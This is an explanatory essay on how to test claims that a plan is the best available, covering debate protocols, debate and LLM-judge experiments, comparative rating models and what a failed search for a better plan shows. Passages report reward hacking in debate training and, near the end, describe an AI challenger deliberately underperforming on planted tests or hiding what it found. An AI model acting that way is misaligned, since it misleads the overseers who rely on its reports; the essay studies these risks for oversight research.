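Even sincere debaters have limited computing power, and theorists have designed several protocols since 2018 to account for this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier one, doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out her whole argument in a form that a person could check and Bob looks for a mistake in it. Li and colleagues point out that the judge then has to answer only one question, but the debaters' work still grows with the full length of the argument. This is manageable if Alice has a short certificate, but if she has to rule out every selection from forty projects separately, she must write more than a trillion lines.

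Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid writing everything out without letting Alice hide a flaw. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors illustrate the difficulty with a number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number has no factors, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains none. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and find that it isn't, so they know that one of her claims about the intervals must be false. But no known method finds the factors quickly, so Bob can't say which one.

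A challenger to an optimality claim can be in the same position. In the game of Chomp, both debaters can prove that some opening beats the recommended one. If Alice divides the openings into groups and claims that none of the groups contains a winning opening, Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one group but may not know which.

In the new protocol, Bob doesn't have to know which part of Alice's claim is false. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward if his later estimates, or finally the judge, show that she was right. Suppose exactly one of ten sub-claims is false, and Bob can't tell which. He gives each a one in ten chance of being false. If Alice can't tell either, she can't expect to gain by challenging his estimates.

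That is almost what a challenger without a better plan needs, but the protocol drops counterarguments altogether, so Bob never names a rival plan and the judge doesn't get a better one from the debate. Bringing counterarguments back is another of the UK AI Security Institute's open problems. The main theorem also covers only questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that someone could check in a reasonable time, and a true claim that a plan is optimal may have no such proof.

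The remaining difficulty is that Alice's argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion requires all q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q, because in the worst case the errors never occur together and their chances add up.

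An honest Alice who divides her claim d times has a guaranteed expected reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Suppose she halves the selections of forty projects until each group contains one selection. Then ρ is 2 and d is 40, and the formula gives her about one part in 2.2 trillion. No practical amount of training would detect that. Bob's estimates have to be more precise than this reward, and his cost grows with the inverse square of the precision, which multiplies it by about 5 × 10²⁴. (An argument this long falls outside the theorem, and these figures show why.)

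Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

Li and colleagues' protocol has the same weakness. The guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the number of sub-claims in each division and d is the number of successive divisions. Having Alice divide the options differently doesn't make her easier to catch. For example, the chance is one in 2⁴⁰ whether she halves the options forty times or divides them once into 2⁴⁰ sub-claims.

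Under the lower limit for black-box judgement, Bob and the judge together need to ask at least 0.8 × 2⁴⁰ questions, or about 880 billion, to be right at least 90% of the time on an argument of this kind. The limit holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge in any way he likes.

Once Bob has found a rival plan, debate can save the judge a lot of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) shows that she needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to check a calculation with s elementary steps. If comparing two very large plans takes a million steps, she reads about 20 bits to find the disputed step and three more to check it. This works when the plans are scored by a formula, and it doesn't shorten Bob's search.

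Unless P = NP, no debate protocol can guarantee that Bob will efficiently refute every false claim that a plan is best by naming a better one. If he could do that for any list of worths, the funder could use him as the helper who names improvements and would soon reach the best selection. Bob may still refute many such claims easily.

### What the experiments have tested

Most experiments on debate give the two sides their answers in advance. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates about a reading-comprehension test in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When researchers removed this advantage in 2024, they found no consistent benefit from debate. Some researchers also trained debaters in 2023 and 2024 and told them to argue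 for the wrong answer half the time.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five set-ups, and several language models as judges, on statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one assigned a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why some starting figures are below 50%.

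| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's loss, but the changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and for consultancy with people were not. Debate helped people whose first answers were wrong, but their score of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a challenger with a better plan could not count on one judge to recognise it.

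A training experiment at Google DeepMind comes closer to pitting a claimant against a challenger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one debater, Alice, solve a mathematics problem and then had another, Bob, criticise her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. On problems held out of training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without a critic and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. The judge model solved 66.7% of these problems on its own.

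The more important difference was that, after the peak, Alice's accuracy held up for much longer with Bob than without him. On her own, she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and her accuracy fell. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms, because the judge was biased towards long answers and, without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every time. They report that in a similar experiment by another group, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

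Bob had no rival answer in this experiment. He only had to show that Alice's answer was wrong. That is enough in mathematics, where a final answer is either correct or not, but a plan can be free of errors and still not be the best.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) used the same arrangement of an answer and a critic on code and logic tasks. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge, so it is unclear how much a debate over two plans would gain from further moves like those about the passport.

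Cooperation may sometimes work better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models tried to resolve their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This did better than debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of models. Cooperation is also closer to an ordinary conversation, in which Alice could suggest Hawaii.

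To refute a false claim that a plan is the best available, Bob has to find a better plan and then convince the judge that it is better. If he finds one in 10% of cases and the judge recognises it as better in 60% of those, he refutes only 6% of false claims. Experiments that assign both answers to the debaters measure only how often the judge recognises the better one, so they can't show how often a debater would have found it.

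Researchers could measure both on problems whose best plan they already know, such as round-trip problems with a route proven to be the shortest. Alice would claim that a slightly longer route is the shortest, and Bob would get a fixed amount of computing time but not the solution. They could count how often Bob finds a shorter route and, separately, how often the judge accepts it. They could then repeat the test with more computing time, or on problems built to defeat local search, to see how quickly his success rate changes.

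## Judging which of two plans is better

A judge can compare two round trips by their total lengths. Two housing policies, or two designs for a hospital's power supply, have no similar total to compare, so she has to rely on her opinion. She may be able to say which plan is better even if she can't say how good either one is.

### Comparing without scoring

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how people judge which of two things is better. He assumed that each thing has a fixed quality, but that the impression it makes on a judge varies from one look to the next. When she compares two things, she picks the one that makes the stronger impression. The closer they are in quality, the more often she picks the worse one. The share of comparisons that one of them wins therefore measures how much they differ in quality, although the judge never gives a number.

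Comparing also removes errors that affect both plans equally. Suppose hospital design X deserves 5 points more than design Y. The engineer's strictness varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points, and her impression of each design varies separately with a standard deviation of 5 points. Assume both errors follow a bell curve. If she scores the designs on different days, X gets the higher score only 62% of the time. If she compares them side by side, her strictness that day cancels out, and she prefers X 76% of the time.

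Irving and colleagues give the example of an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game. She can't evaluate their moves, but she can estimate which player is better, since the winner probably is. To identify the winner, she only has to check that they follow the rules and count the points at the end. Two power supplies can't play each other, so in a debate their advocates argue instead, and the result depends on the advocates as well as on the plans.

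### Turning comparisons into ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each plan i a positive strength sᵢ. The probability that the judge prefers plan i to plan j is then

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose designs A, B and C have strengths 7, 3 and 2. The judge prefers A to B 7/(7+3) = 70% of the time, B to C 3/(3+2) = 60% of the time, and A to C 7/(7+2) ≈ 78% of the time. In practice nobody knows the strengths at first, so one collects the judge's verdicts and looks for the strengths that make them most likely.

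Elo ratings, used in chess, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference. A design rated 400 points above another should win 10 out of 11 comparisons.

Ratings show only how plans compare with each other. Doubling every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a high rating doesn't show that the top plan is any good. A large gap between two ratings also doesn't mean a large gain. If two designs are identical except that one has cables costing €200 less, a careful judge will prefer the cheaper one every time, and the gap between their ratings in the model will be infinite. So the two sides can't use a gap in ratings as the margin.

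### Evidence from schools

Examiners use comparative judging for essays and other work that is hard to mark. They read two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a program turns the choices into a scale. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 such assessments. Each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.7, and 26 to 37 for a reliability of 0.9. (Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from the work and not from chance in the judging.)

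Comparing essays in pairs can take much longer than marking them individually. Each comparison covers two essays, so 100 essays with 30 comparisons each require 1,500 comparisons. At three minutes per comparison, that takes 75 hours, while marking each essay once, at five minutes per essay, takes a little over eight hours.

High reliability also shows only that the judges agree. Examiners who all favour long essays will produce a very reliable ranking. A program that uses earlier results to choose which essays to compare next can greatly inflate the reliability figure, as Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed with simulations in 2015.

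### Language models as judges

AI developers often use language models as judges, to score each answer on its own or to choose between two. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on two sets of answers. One had 1,131 human verdicts, most by experts, on ordinary chatbot answers. The other had 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked good but didn't follow it. The table shows how often the model agreed with the people.

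| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored singly | Ordinary pairs, compared | Deceptive pairs, scored singly | Deceptive pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing worked better than scoring on the ordinary pairs and worse on the deceptive ones. Some of its advantage on the ordinary pairs may come from the coarser scoring scale used there, which produces more ties. The deceptive pairs matter more for debate, since a challenger wins by making his plan look better than the claimant's.

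The model judges often identified the flaw but still chose the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses. Asking for an explanation before the verdict made four of six models less accurate on the deceptive pairs.

Having the model assess each answer separately and then compare the two using both assessments helped more. GPT-4o mini's agreement rose from 68.0% to 78.1% on the deceptive pairs but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% on the ordinary ones. GPT-4o's agreement hardly changed on either. A person judging two hospital designs could do the same by writing down how well each one meets the agreed terms before comparing them.

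### Style, length and order

A debater can also make a plan more attractive without improving it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four models judge pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewritten answer beat the other in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. All three styles worked about equally well. These figures measure how often the judges changed their verdicts, not how often they were wrong, and an answer that had lost narrowly may have needed only a slight boost to win.

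In another test, the researchers knew the right verdict because they used 400 questions, each with three format rules that a program could check. When both answers obeyed all the rules, the judges should have declared a tie. The judges gave such answers equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared the answers directly. The instructions allowed ties and told the judges to ignore length.

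This failure to recognise ties is serious for optimality claims, because a tie should leave the claim standing, but a judge who never declares one may well pick the rival for sounding more confident. Tripathi and colleagues also tested confident answers that broke some of the rules. The judges became much less accurate in direct comparisons, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, but stayed about as accurate when scoring answers one at a time.

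Scoring each plan separately works better when the judge can check each one against a clear standard, or when the rival plan may be no better than the original. Comparing the plans directly works better when nobody is trying to deceive the judge and the difference is hard to see by looking at either plan alone.

The order in which a judge sees two plans can matter as much as their style. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare answers from 20 models, showing them each pair in both orders. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged sets of three answers to the same instruction, swapping the order changed at least one of the three preferences in over 96% of the sets. Averaging the two orders turned many of its verdicts into near ties. It therefore makes sense to count a win for the challenger only if the judge prefers it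 in both orders.

All the judges in these experiments are models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose a hospital compares three designs on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | X | Y | Z |
| Reliability | Y | Z | X |
| Noise | Z | X | Y |

The judge prefers whichever design is better on more of the criteria. X beats Y on cost and noise, Y beats Z on cost and reliability, and Z beats X on reliability and noise. Each design loses to another, so none of the three is best under this judge. No scoring function v can match these preferences, because it would have to satisfy v(X) > v(Y) > v(Z) > v(X).

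If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, whoever sets the order of the comparisons can choose the winner. If she compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, Z wins. If she starts with Y and Z, X wins, and if she starts with X and Z, Y wins. A challenger whose design is one of the three can refute the claim that another is best, but he can't truthfully claim that his own is best, because it also loses to one of the others.

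Xu and colleagues counted how often model judges produced such cycles. With GPT-4 Turbo, cycles appeared in 4% of cases when the three answers came from models of clearly different ability, and in 8% when the models were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in both cases. Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences contained very little information about which answer was best.

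Even a judge with a consistent underlying ranking will produce some cycles by mistake. If she compares three plans in pairs and is right about each pair 70% of the time, independently, she produces a cycle in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases. One can test whether a cycle is real by repeating the comparisons many times and taking the majority for each pair, which tends to remove cycles caused by chance errors but leaves real ones.

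Changing the judge's instructions has not helped much. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist reduced cycles slightly. Step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both order sensitivity and cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the improvements from six such prompts as limited.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, the cycles among the 20 models disappeared, but some inconsistency remained. One model won 50% of comparisons against a second, which won 68% against a third. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first should also have won 68% against the third, but it won 72%. A judge choosing one power supply for one hospital can't remove cycles this way, because there are no other tasks to average over.

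These small inconsistencies changed the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by how often each beat a fixed opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank every time. The rankings matched human rankings a little better when they were based on Bradley-Terry ratings from comparisons of every pair of models, with a correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%.

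If the hospital likewise called the highest-rated design the best, the claim would change to "wins most often against these rivals", and adding or removing a rival could change the winner. To restore the original meaning, it would need weights or a similar rule, as the cement works did for its filters.

A debater could also exploit a judge who ranks several plans at once. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama models to rank three answers, then replaced one of the three. This reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. A debater could add a third plan that he doesn't expect to win, just to make his own look better.

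### Plans that are too different to compare

Sometimes a judge prefers neither plan but doesn't think they are equally good. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different for anyone to answer with confidence. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. Otherwise, a debater would have to bluff whenever a question had no good answer.

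The plea must sometimes fail, because otherwise the debaters would use it on every question and the judge would learn nothing. Bob can therefore reply by showing an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. If the traveller can't weigh Bali's beaches against Alaska's glaciers, pointing to the beaches isn't enough. But if Bali costs €3,000 less and she would gladly give up the glaciers to save that much, Alice's plea fails.

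A small discount helps tell incomparable plans from equal ones. If the traveller thought the two trips were equal, taking €50 off Bali would make her choose it. If she still can't decide, they aren't equal. Bob can then ask how large a discount she would need to decide. If €1,000 is enough, her uncertainty has a limit, and he can defeat the plea with any rival that beats Bali by at least that much.

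Bob can also choose a rival plan that is easier to compare with Alice's. The same trip to Alaska with a cheaper flight differs from her plan in only one way, so she can't say the two are too different to compare.

Even if Alice successfully pleads that Bali and Alaska are incomparable, she may have to give up part of her claim. "No destination is better than Alaska" can still be true, but "Alaska is at least as good as every other destination" is false. The two statements mean the same thing when the judge can rank every pair of destinations, so the two sides may not notice that they need to choose between them.

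Irving and colleagues also consider the claim that a game is too long to settle within the debate. If two debaters have 100 moves to settle who wins a game, Alice can claim that it will take longer. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim.

People can only partly check whether the rules strike the right balance. Irving and colleagues point out that people would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. But people might not notice if she answered confidently when she should have pleaded ignorance and Bob couldn't win by objecting.

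### How errors add up

Suppose a judge picks the better of any two plans 70% of the time, and eight plans enter a knockout contest. The best plan has to win three rounds, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. If five independent judges decide each match by majority vote, the majority is right 84% of the time, and the best plan wins the contest about 59% of the time. This takes 35 verdicts instead of seven. Raising the best plan's chance of winning the contest to 90% would take 19 judges per match, or 133 verdicts.

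Errors threaten a true optimality claim even more, because the claimed plan has to survive every challenge. If it really is the best of the eight and faces the other seven in turn, it beats them all only 8% of the time with one judge and 29% of the time with panels of five. The real figures should be higher, since some rivals will be obviously worse. A challenger who is allowed to keep submitting rivals will eventually refute almost any claim by luck.

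One remedy is to have a new panel of five recheck every rival that wins. The true claim then survives all seven challenges 83% of the time. But a rival that really is better wins only 70% of the time, because both panels have to choose it.

These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. If all five are misled by the same confident style, four of them add nothing. Suppose that in half the matches they all give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time, and in the other half they decide independently. The best of the eight plans then wins 45% of the time instead of 59%. A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. If a misleading feature leaves each judge only 30% likely to be right about a pair, and they decide independently, a majority of five is right 16% of the time.

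Judges that run on different models may not be independent. The four models that Tripathi and colleagues tested came from two developers and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, but each changed its preference in 32% to 38% of direct comparisons after the rewriting. The models didn't necessarily change their preferences on the same pairs, but a shared bias toward confident answers makes such overlap more likely.

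People share biases too. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, or giving more weight to better judges, as a possible remedy for belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already believes. But if most people hold the same false belief, most of a random panel will usually hold it too.

### A tournament of scientific hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses comparisons to choose among many proposals (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). A scientist states a research goal, and copies of Google's Gemini model with different instructions propose hypotheses, review them and rank them in a tournament.

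Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The system compares high-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and lower-ranked ones through a single comparison. It tends to pair similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and high-ranked ones. Other copies combine, simplify or extend the leading hypotheses. Each revised version enters the tournament alongside the original instead of replacing it, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea without winning.

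In tests of the ranking method, simple comparisons favoured whichever hypothesis appeared second. Simulated debates reduced this bias and were better at identifying the stronger of two high-ranked ideas.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. They grouped the system's answers into bands of 50 rating points and found that higher bands generally contained a larger share of correct answers. The highest-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. Because easy questions might have filled the top bands, they also recorded how often Gemini alone answered the same questions correctly. These results are good evidence that the ratings track correctness on questions with one right answer, but a research hypothesis can be correct and still be less useful than another.

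The evidence from experts is weaker. For 11 research goals, the experts who had set them ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three other AI models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is the top. But random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions. Four language models also preferred Co-Scientist's proposals, though two of them were versions of Gemini and may have shared the tournament judge's biases.

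Oncologists also chose five existing drugs for laboratory testing from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In a later round, one of three candidates did. These results support the hypotheses, but they don't show that highly rated hypotheses do better than low-rated ones, because the laboratory didn't test any low-rated ones.

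Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system spent more time on them, and Gottweis and colleagues saw no sign that the ratings were levelling off. They point out that the system produces these ratings itself, without an independent measure of the truth. It also feeds lessons from past matches into later rounds, so some of the increase may come from learning what the judge rates highly. If the system had claimed halfway through that its leading hypothesis was the best it could find, its later work would often have refuted the claim, at least by its own ratings.

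## Deciding what follows when no better plan is produced

Suppose the hospital's engineer hires a challenger to look for a cheaper power supply, and he finds none. There may be no cheaper design, or he may have missed one. How much more she should trust the claim depends on how likely he was to find a cheaper design if one existed.

### What a failed search is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a better plan exists, and let d be the probability that the challenger finds one if it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a better plan exists after a failed search is

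p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose half of 100 claims are false, so that p is 0.5. If d is 60%, the challenger refutes 30 of the 50 false claims. That leaves 70 claims standing, of which 20 are false, so the probability that a standing claim is false is 20/70, or about 0.29. If d is only 10%, he refutes five false claims and misses 45, and the probability is 45/95, or about 0.47. This is close to the original 0.5, so he has learned almost nothing from failing to find a better plan.

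| Probability of a better plan before the search | After a failure with d = 10% | With d = 60% | With d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Each failed search multiplies the odds that a better plan exists by 1 − d. Nine failed searches with a d of 10% multiply the odds by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, which lowers them about as much as one failed search with a d of 60%. This holds only if the searches are independent.

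In a debate, d also has to account for whether the judge recognizes a better plan when shown one. With the 6% chance of refutation in the earlier example, a debate without a successful refutation lowers the probability that a better plan exists only from 0.5 to about 0.48.

The engineer also needs a separate d for each kind of improvement. A challenger who looks for a cheaper supplier for every component will find most of the small savings, but he may have almost no chance of finding a different layout that halves the cost. If he finds nothing, that is good evidence that there are no small savings but very poor evidence that there is no better layout.

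Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning the no alternatives argument. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when failing to find an alternative to a theory supports the theory, and give string theory as an example. They argue that if many clever scientists have looked for a serious alternative and failed, we should expect fewer alternatives to exist, which makes the theory more likely to be right. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that this can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. The objection matters less for a claim that a plan is the best available, because that is itself a claim about the alternatives.

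A more relevant worry is that the search may have failed because the problem is hard. The original proof assumed that the number of alternatives doesn't depend on how complex the problem is. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version without that assumption. But even when a failed search supports a claim, the support may be tiny, as it is when d is 10%.

### What 59 random plans can show

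If the challenger picks plans at random, he can calculate his chance of finding one in the best 5%. Each plan has a 95% chance of falling outside that group. If he draws 59 plans independently, the chance that they all fall outside it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, so he can be 95% confident that at least one is in the best 5%. With 58 draws, the confidence is just below 95%. The total number of possible plans makes no difference.

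The engineer can use the same calculation to test the claimed plan. If more than 5% of the designs were better than it, 59 draws would include a better one over 95% of the time. So if none of the 59 is better, she can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the designs are. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 draws, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

The result applies only to the population that the challenger samples. If he gets his 59 designs by asking a language model, that population is the designs the model tends to write, which may leave out most of what the hospital could build. Also, 5% can be a lot of plans, such as about 55 billion selections when there are forty projects.

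A plan in the top 5% can also be far from the best in value. Suppose there are 100,000 designs. Ten use an unusual layout and cost €1 million each, and the rest are spread evenly between €2 million and €3 million. The best of 59 draws will typically cost about €2.02 million, which is well inside the top 5% but twice the cost of the best design. The chance that the 59 draws include one of the ten is about 0.6%. The gap can be even larger in the diamond problems, where a next-best tour of 80 cities can be a million times as long as the best one, although only one of more than 10¹¹⁶ tours beats it.

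Given this limit, ordinal optimisation aims for a plan that ranks well instead of the best plan. Ho and colleagues introduced it in 1992 for systems that engineers evaluate by simulation. *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Selecting Top-m Alternatives* (2021) gives the two ideas behind it: putting plans in order is easier than measuring each one accurately, and picking out some good plans is easier than picking the best. *Simulation optimization* (2017), a review of the field, describes it as suitable when there are too many alternatives to find the best one.

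*Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) defines a version in which one scores a random sample of plans imperfectly and keeps the few with the best scores. The method succeeds if at least one of those kept is truly in, say, the top 5% of all possible plans. An engineer who scores 59 designs and keeps one has a 95% chance of success if the scores rank the designs perfectly, but only a 5% chance if the scores are pure noise. If she keeps ten, her chance with pure noise rises to 40%.

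### When another draw is no longer worth its cost

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the sampling argument. Suppose a lender trains a model to decide who gets a loan. Training involves random choices, so repeating it produces models that are about equally accurate but differ in the gap between two groups' approval rates. The lender wants a small gap and could keep retraining indefinitely.

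Let u be the smallest gap so far. The expected gain from one more model is the probability that it has a smaller gap, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. A gap can't fall below zero, so the average improvement is at most u. Hays and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of an improvement after t models (for t above 1) is never more than

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

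For 59 models and 95% confidence, this limit is 11.5%, and it holds even if the lender looks at each result and stops whenever it likes. The simpler argument gives a limit of 5%, but only if the lender fixes the number of draws in advance.

If the smallest gap so far is 4 percentage points, the next model will reduce it by at most 0.115 × 4 = 0.46 points on average. Suppose the lender will train another model only if the expected reduction is at least 0.1 points. If the smallest gap stays at 4 points, the lender can stop after about 350 models, or about 160 if it can assume that smaller gaps are at least as rare as larger ones. The lender measures each gap on a limited sample, so the proof also needs an assumption about how much of the best-looking models' measured performance is due to luck.

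Hays and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three public datasets, using large pools of trained models to estimate the real gains from training more models. After about 60 models, each additional one added only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were extremely small after fewer than ten.

A small expected gain doesn't rule out a much better model. If one model in a million had no gap, it would add only 0.000004 points to the expected gain from the next draw. The method therefore supports the claim that another draw isn't worth its cost, but not that the model is the best possible. It also covers only the training procedure that the lender repeats. Hays and colleagues suggest that the lender could then look for improvements elsewhere in the process.

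### Measuring the challenger

Most challengers don't search at random, so someone has to measure how good they are at finding better plans. Counting past successes isn't enough, because the count leaves out the improvements they missed. AlphaEvolve set 13 records on over 50 problems, but nobody knows how many of the other problems have a better solution. The system found about a quarter of the possible improvements if all of them do, and every one if none do.

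The engineer can avoid this difficulty by testing the challenger on plans she already knows how to improve, without telling him how, and counting how many he improves. If he succeeds in 12 cases out of 20, her best estimate of d is 60%. With so few tests, the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so a failed search would lower a probability of 0.5 that a better plan exists to between 0.39 and 0.16.

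The tests have to resemble the real claim. The Lin–Kernighan program always succeeded on the chessboard, so anyone who had measured it there would have trusted its failures on the diamonds far too much.

The easiest way to plant a better plan is to take a good plan and give the challenger a worse version, for example one with a generator that the hospital doesn't need. But an added fault is probably easier to spot than an idea that everyone has missed. Past discoveries make more realistic tests. The engineer could start from the NanoGPT speedrun method that held the record in January 2025 and see whether the challenger finds the later improvements. If the challenger is a language model trained since then, its training data may include them, so she would need an older model or discoveries that nobody has published.

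When two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings can help show how much both have missed. Suppose the hospital's team finds 20 possible savings in the design and an outside team finds 15, with 12 in common. The hospital's team found 12 of the outside team's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the possible savings, there are 20/0.8 = 25 in total. Together the teams have found 23, so about two remain. If they had only three in common, the estimate would be 100, with 68 still to find. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method works only for a plan with many separate faults, because two teams that both find nothing have no overlap to measure.

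The hospital could also offer a reward, say €100,000, for a cheaper design. If a serious search costs €10,000, searching is worthwhile for anyone who thinks their chance of success is above 10%. An unclaimed reward is some evidence that no cheaper design exists, but only if capable people knew about it. The hospital should therefore record who searched and for how long. It should also pay more for larger savings, or people may stop at the first small saving they find.

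### Searches that fail together

Copies of one AI model have the same training and are likely to miss the same designs. Suppose an engineer starts with a 50% probability that a better design exists. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it is of a kind the model never thinks of. Otherwise, each search has a 90% chance of finding it. A single search then has a 45% chance of finding a better design if one exists. If the engineer treated ten failed searches as independent, the probability of a better design would fall from 50% to about 0.25%. But ten searches together have only about a 50% chance of finding one that exists, so the right figure is 33%, and a thousand more copies wouldn't lower it further. If a different challenger with a 20% chance of finding the designs that the model never thinks of also failed, the probability would fall to 29%.

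Shared blind spots also make the comparison of two teams unreliable. If the hospital's design had another 25 savings that neither team could see, the overlap would be the same and the estimate would still be 25, when the true number was 50. Planted tests have a similar weakness, because the engineer can plant only plans that somebody has already thought of.

A challenger may also underperform on purpose, as in exploration hacking. If an AI system does equally badly on the planted tests, the engineer will measure a low d and give its failures little weight. A system that can tell the tests from the real claim is more dangerous. It could find 60% of the planted plans, then report nothing on the real claim regardless of what it had found. She would lower her probability that a better plan exists from 0.5 to 0.29, even though the failure was not evidence. She can reduce this risk by presenting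 tests and real claims in the same form, and by using at least one challenger with nothing to gain if the claim stands.

### Claimants who choose their own rivals

Sometimes the claimant compares the plans itself and reports that its own beat ten alternatives. If it chose weak alternatives, its plan could have beaten them without being the best available, so the report is no evidence for the claim.

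*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change across space and time. Of the 76 articles on fluids that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) compared the new method with a weak baseline, meaning a weaker method than the claim called for. Some of the new methods may still be better than the strongest standard ones, but these comparisons don't show it.

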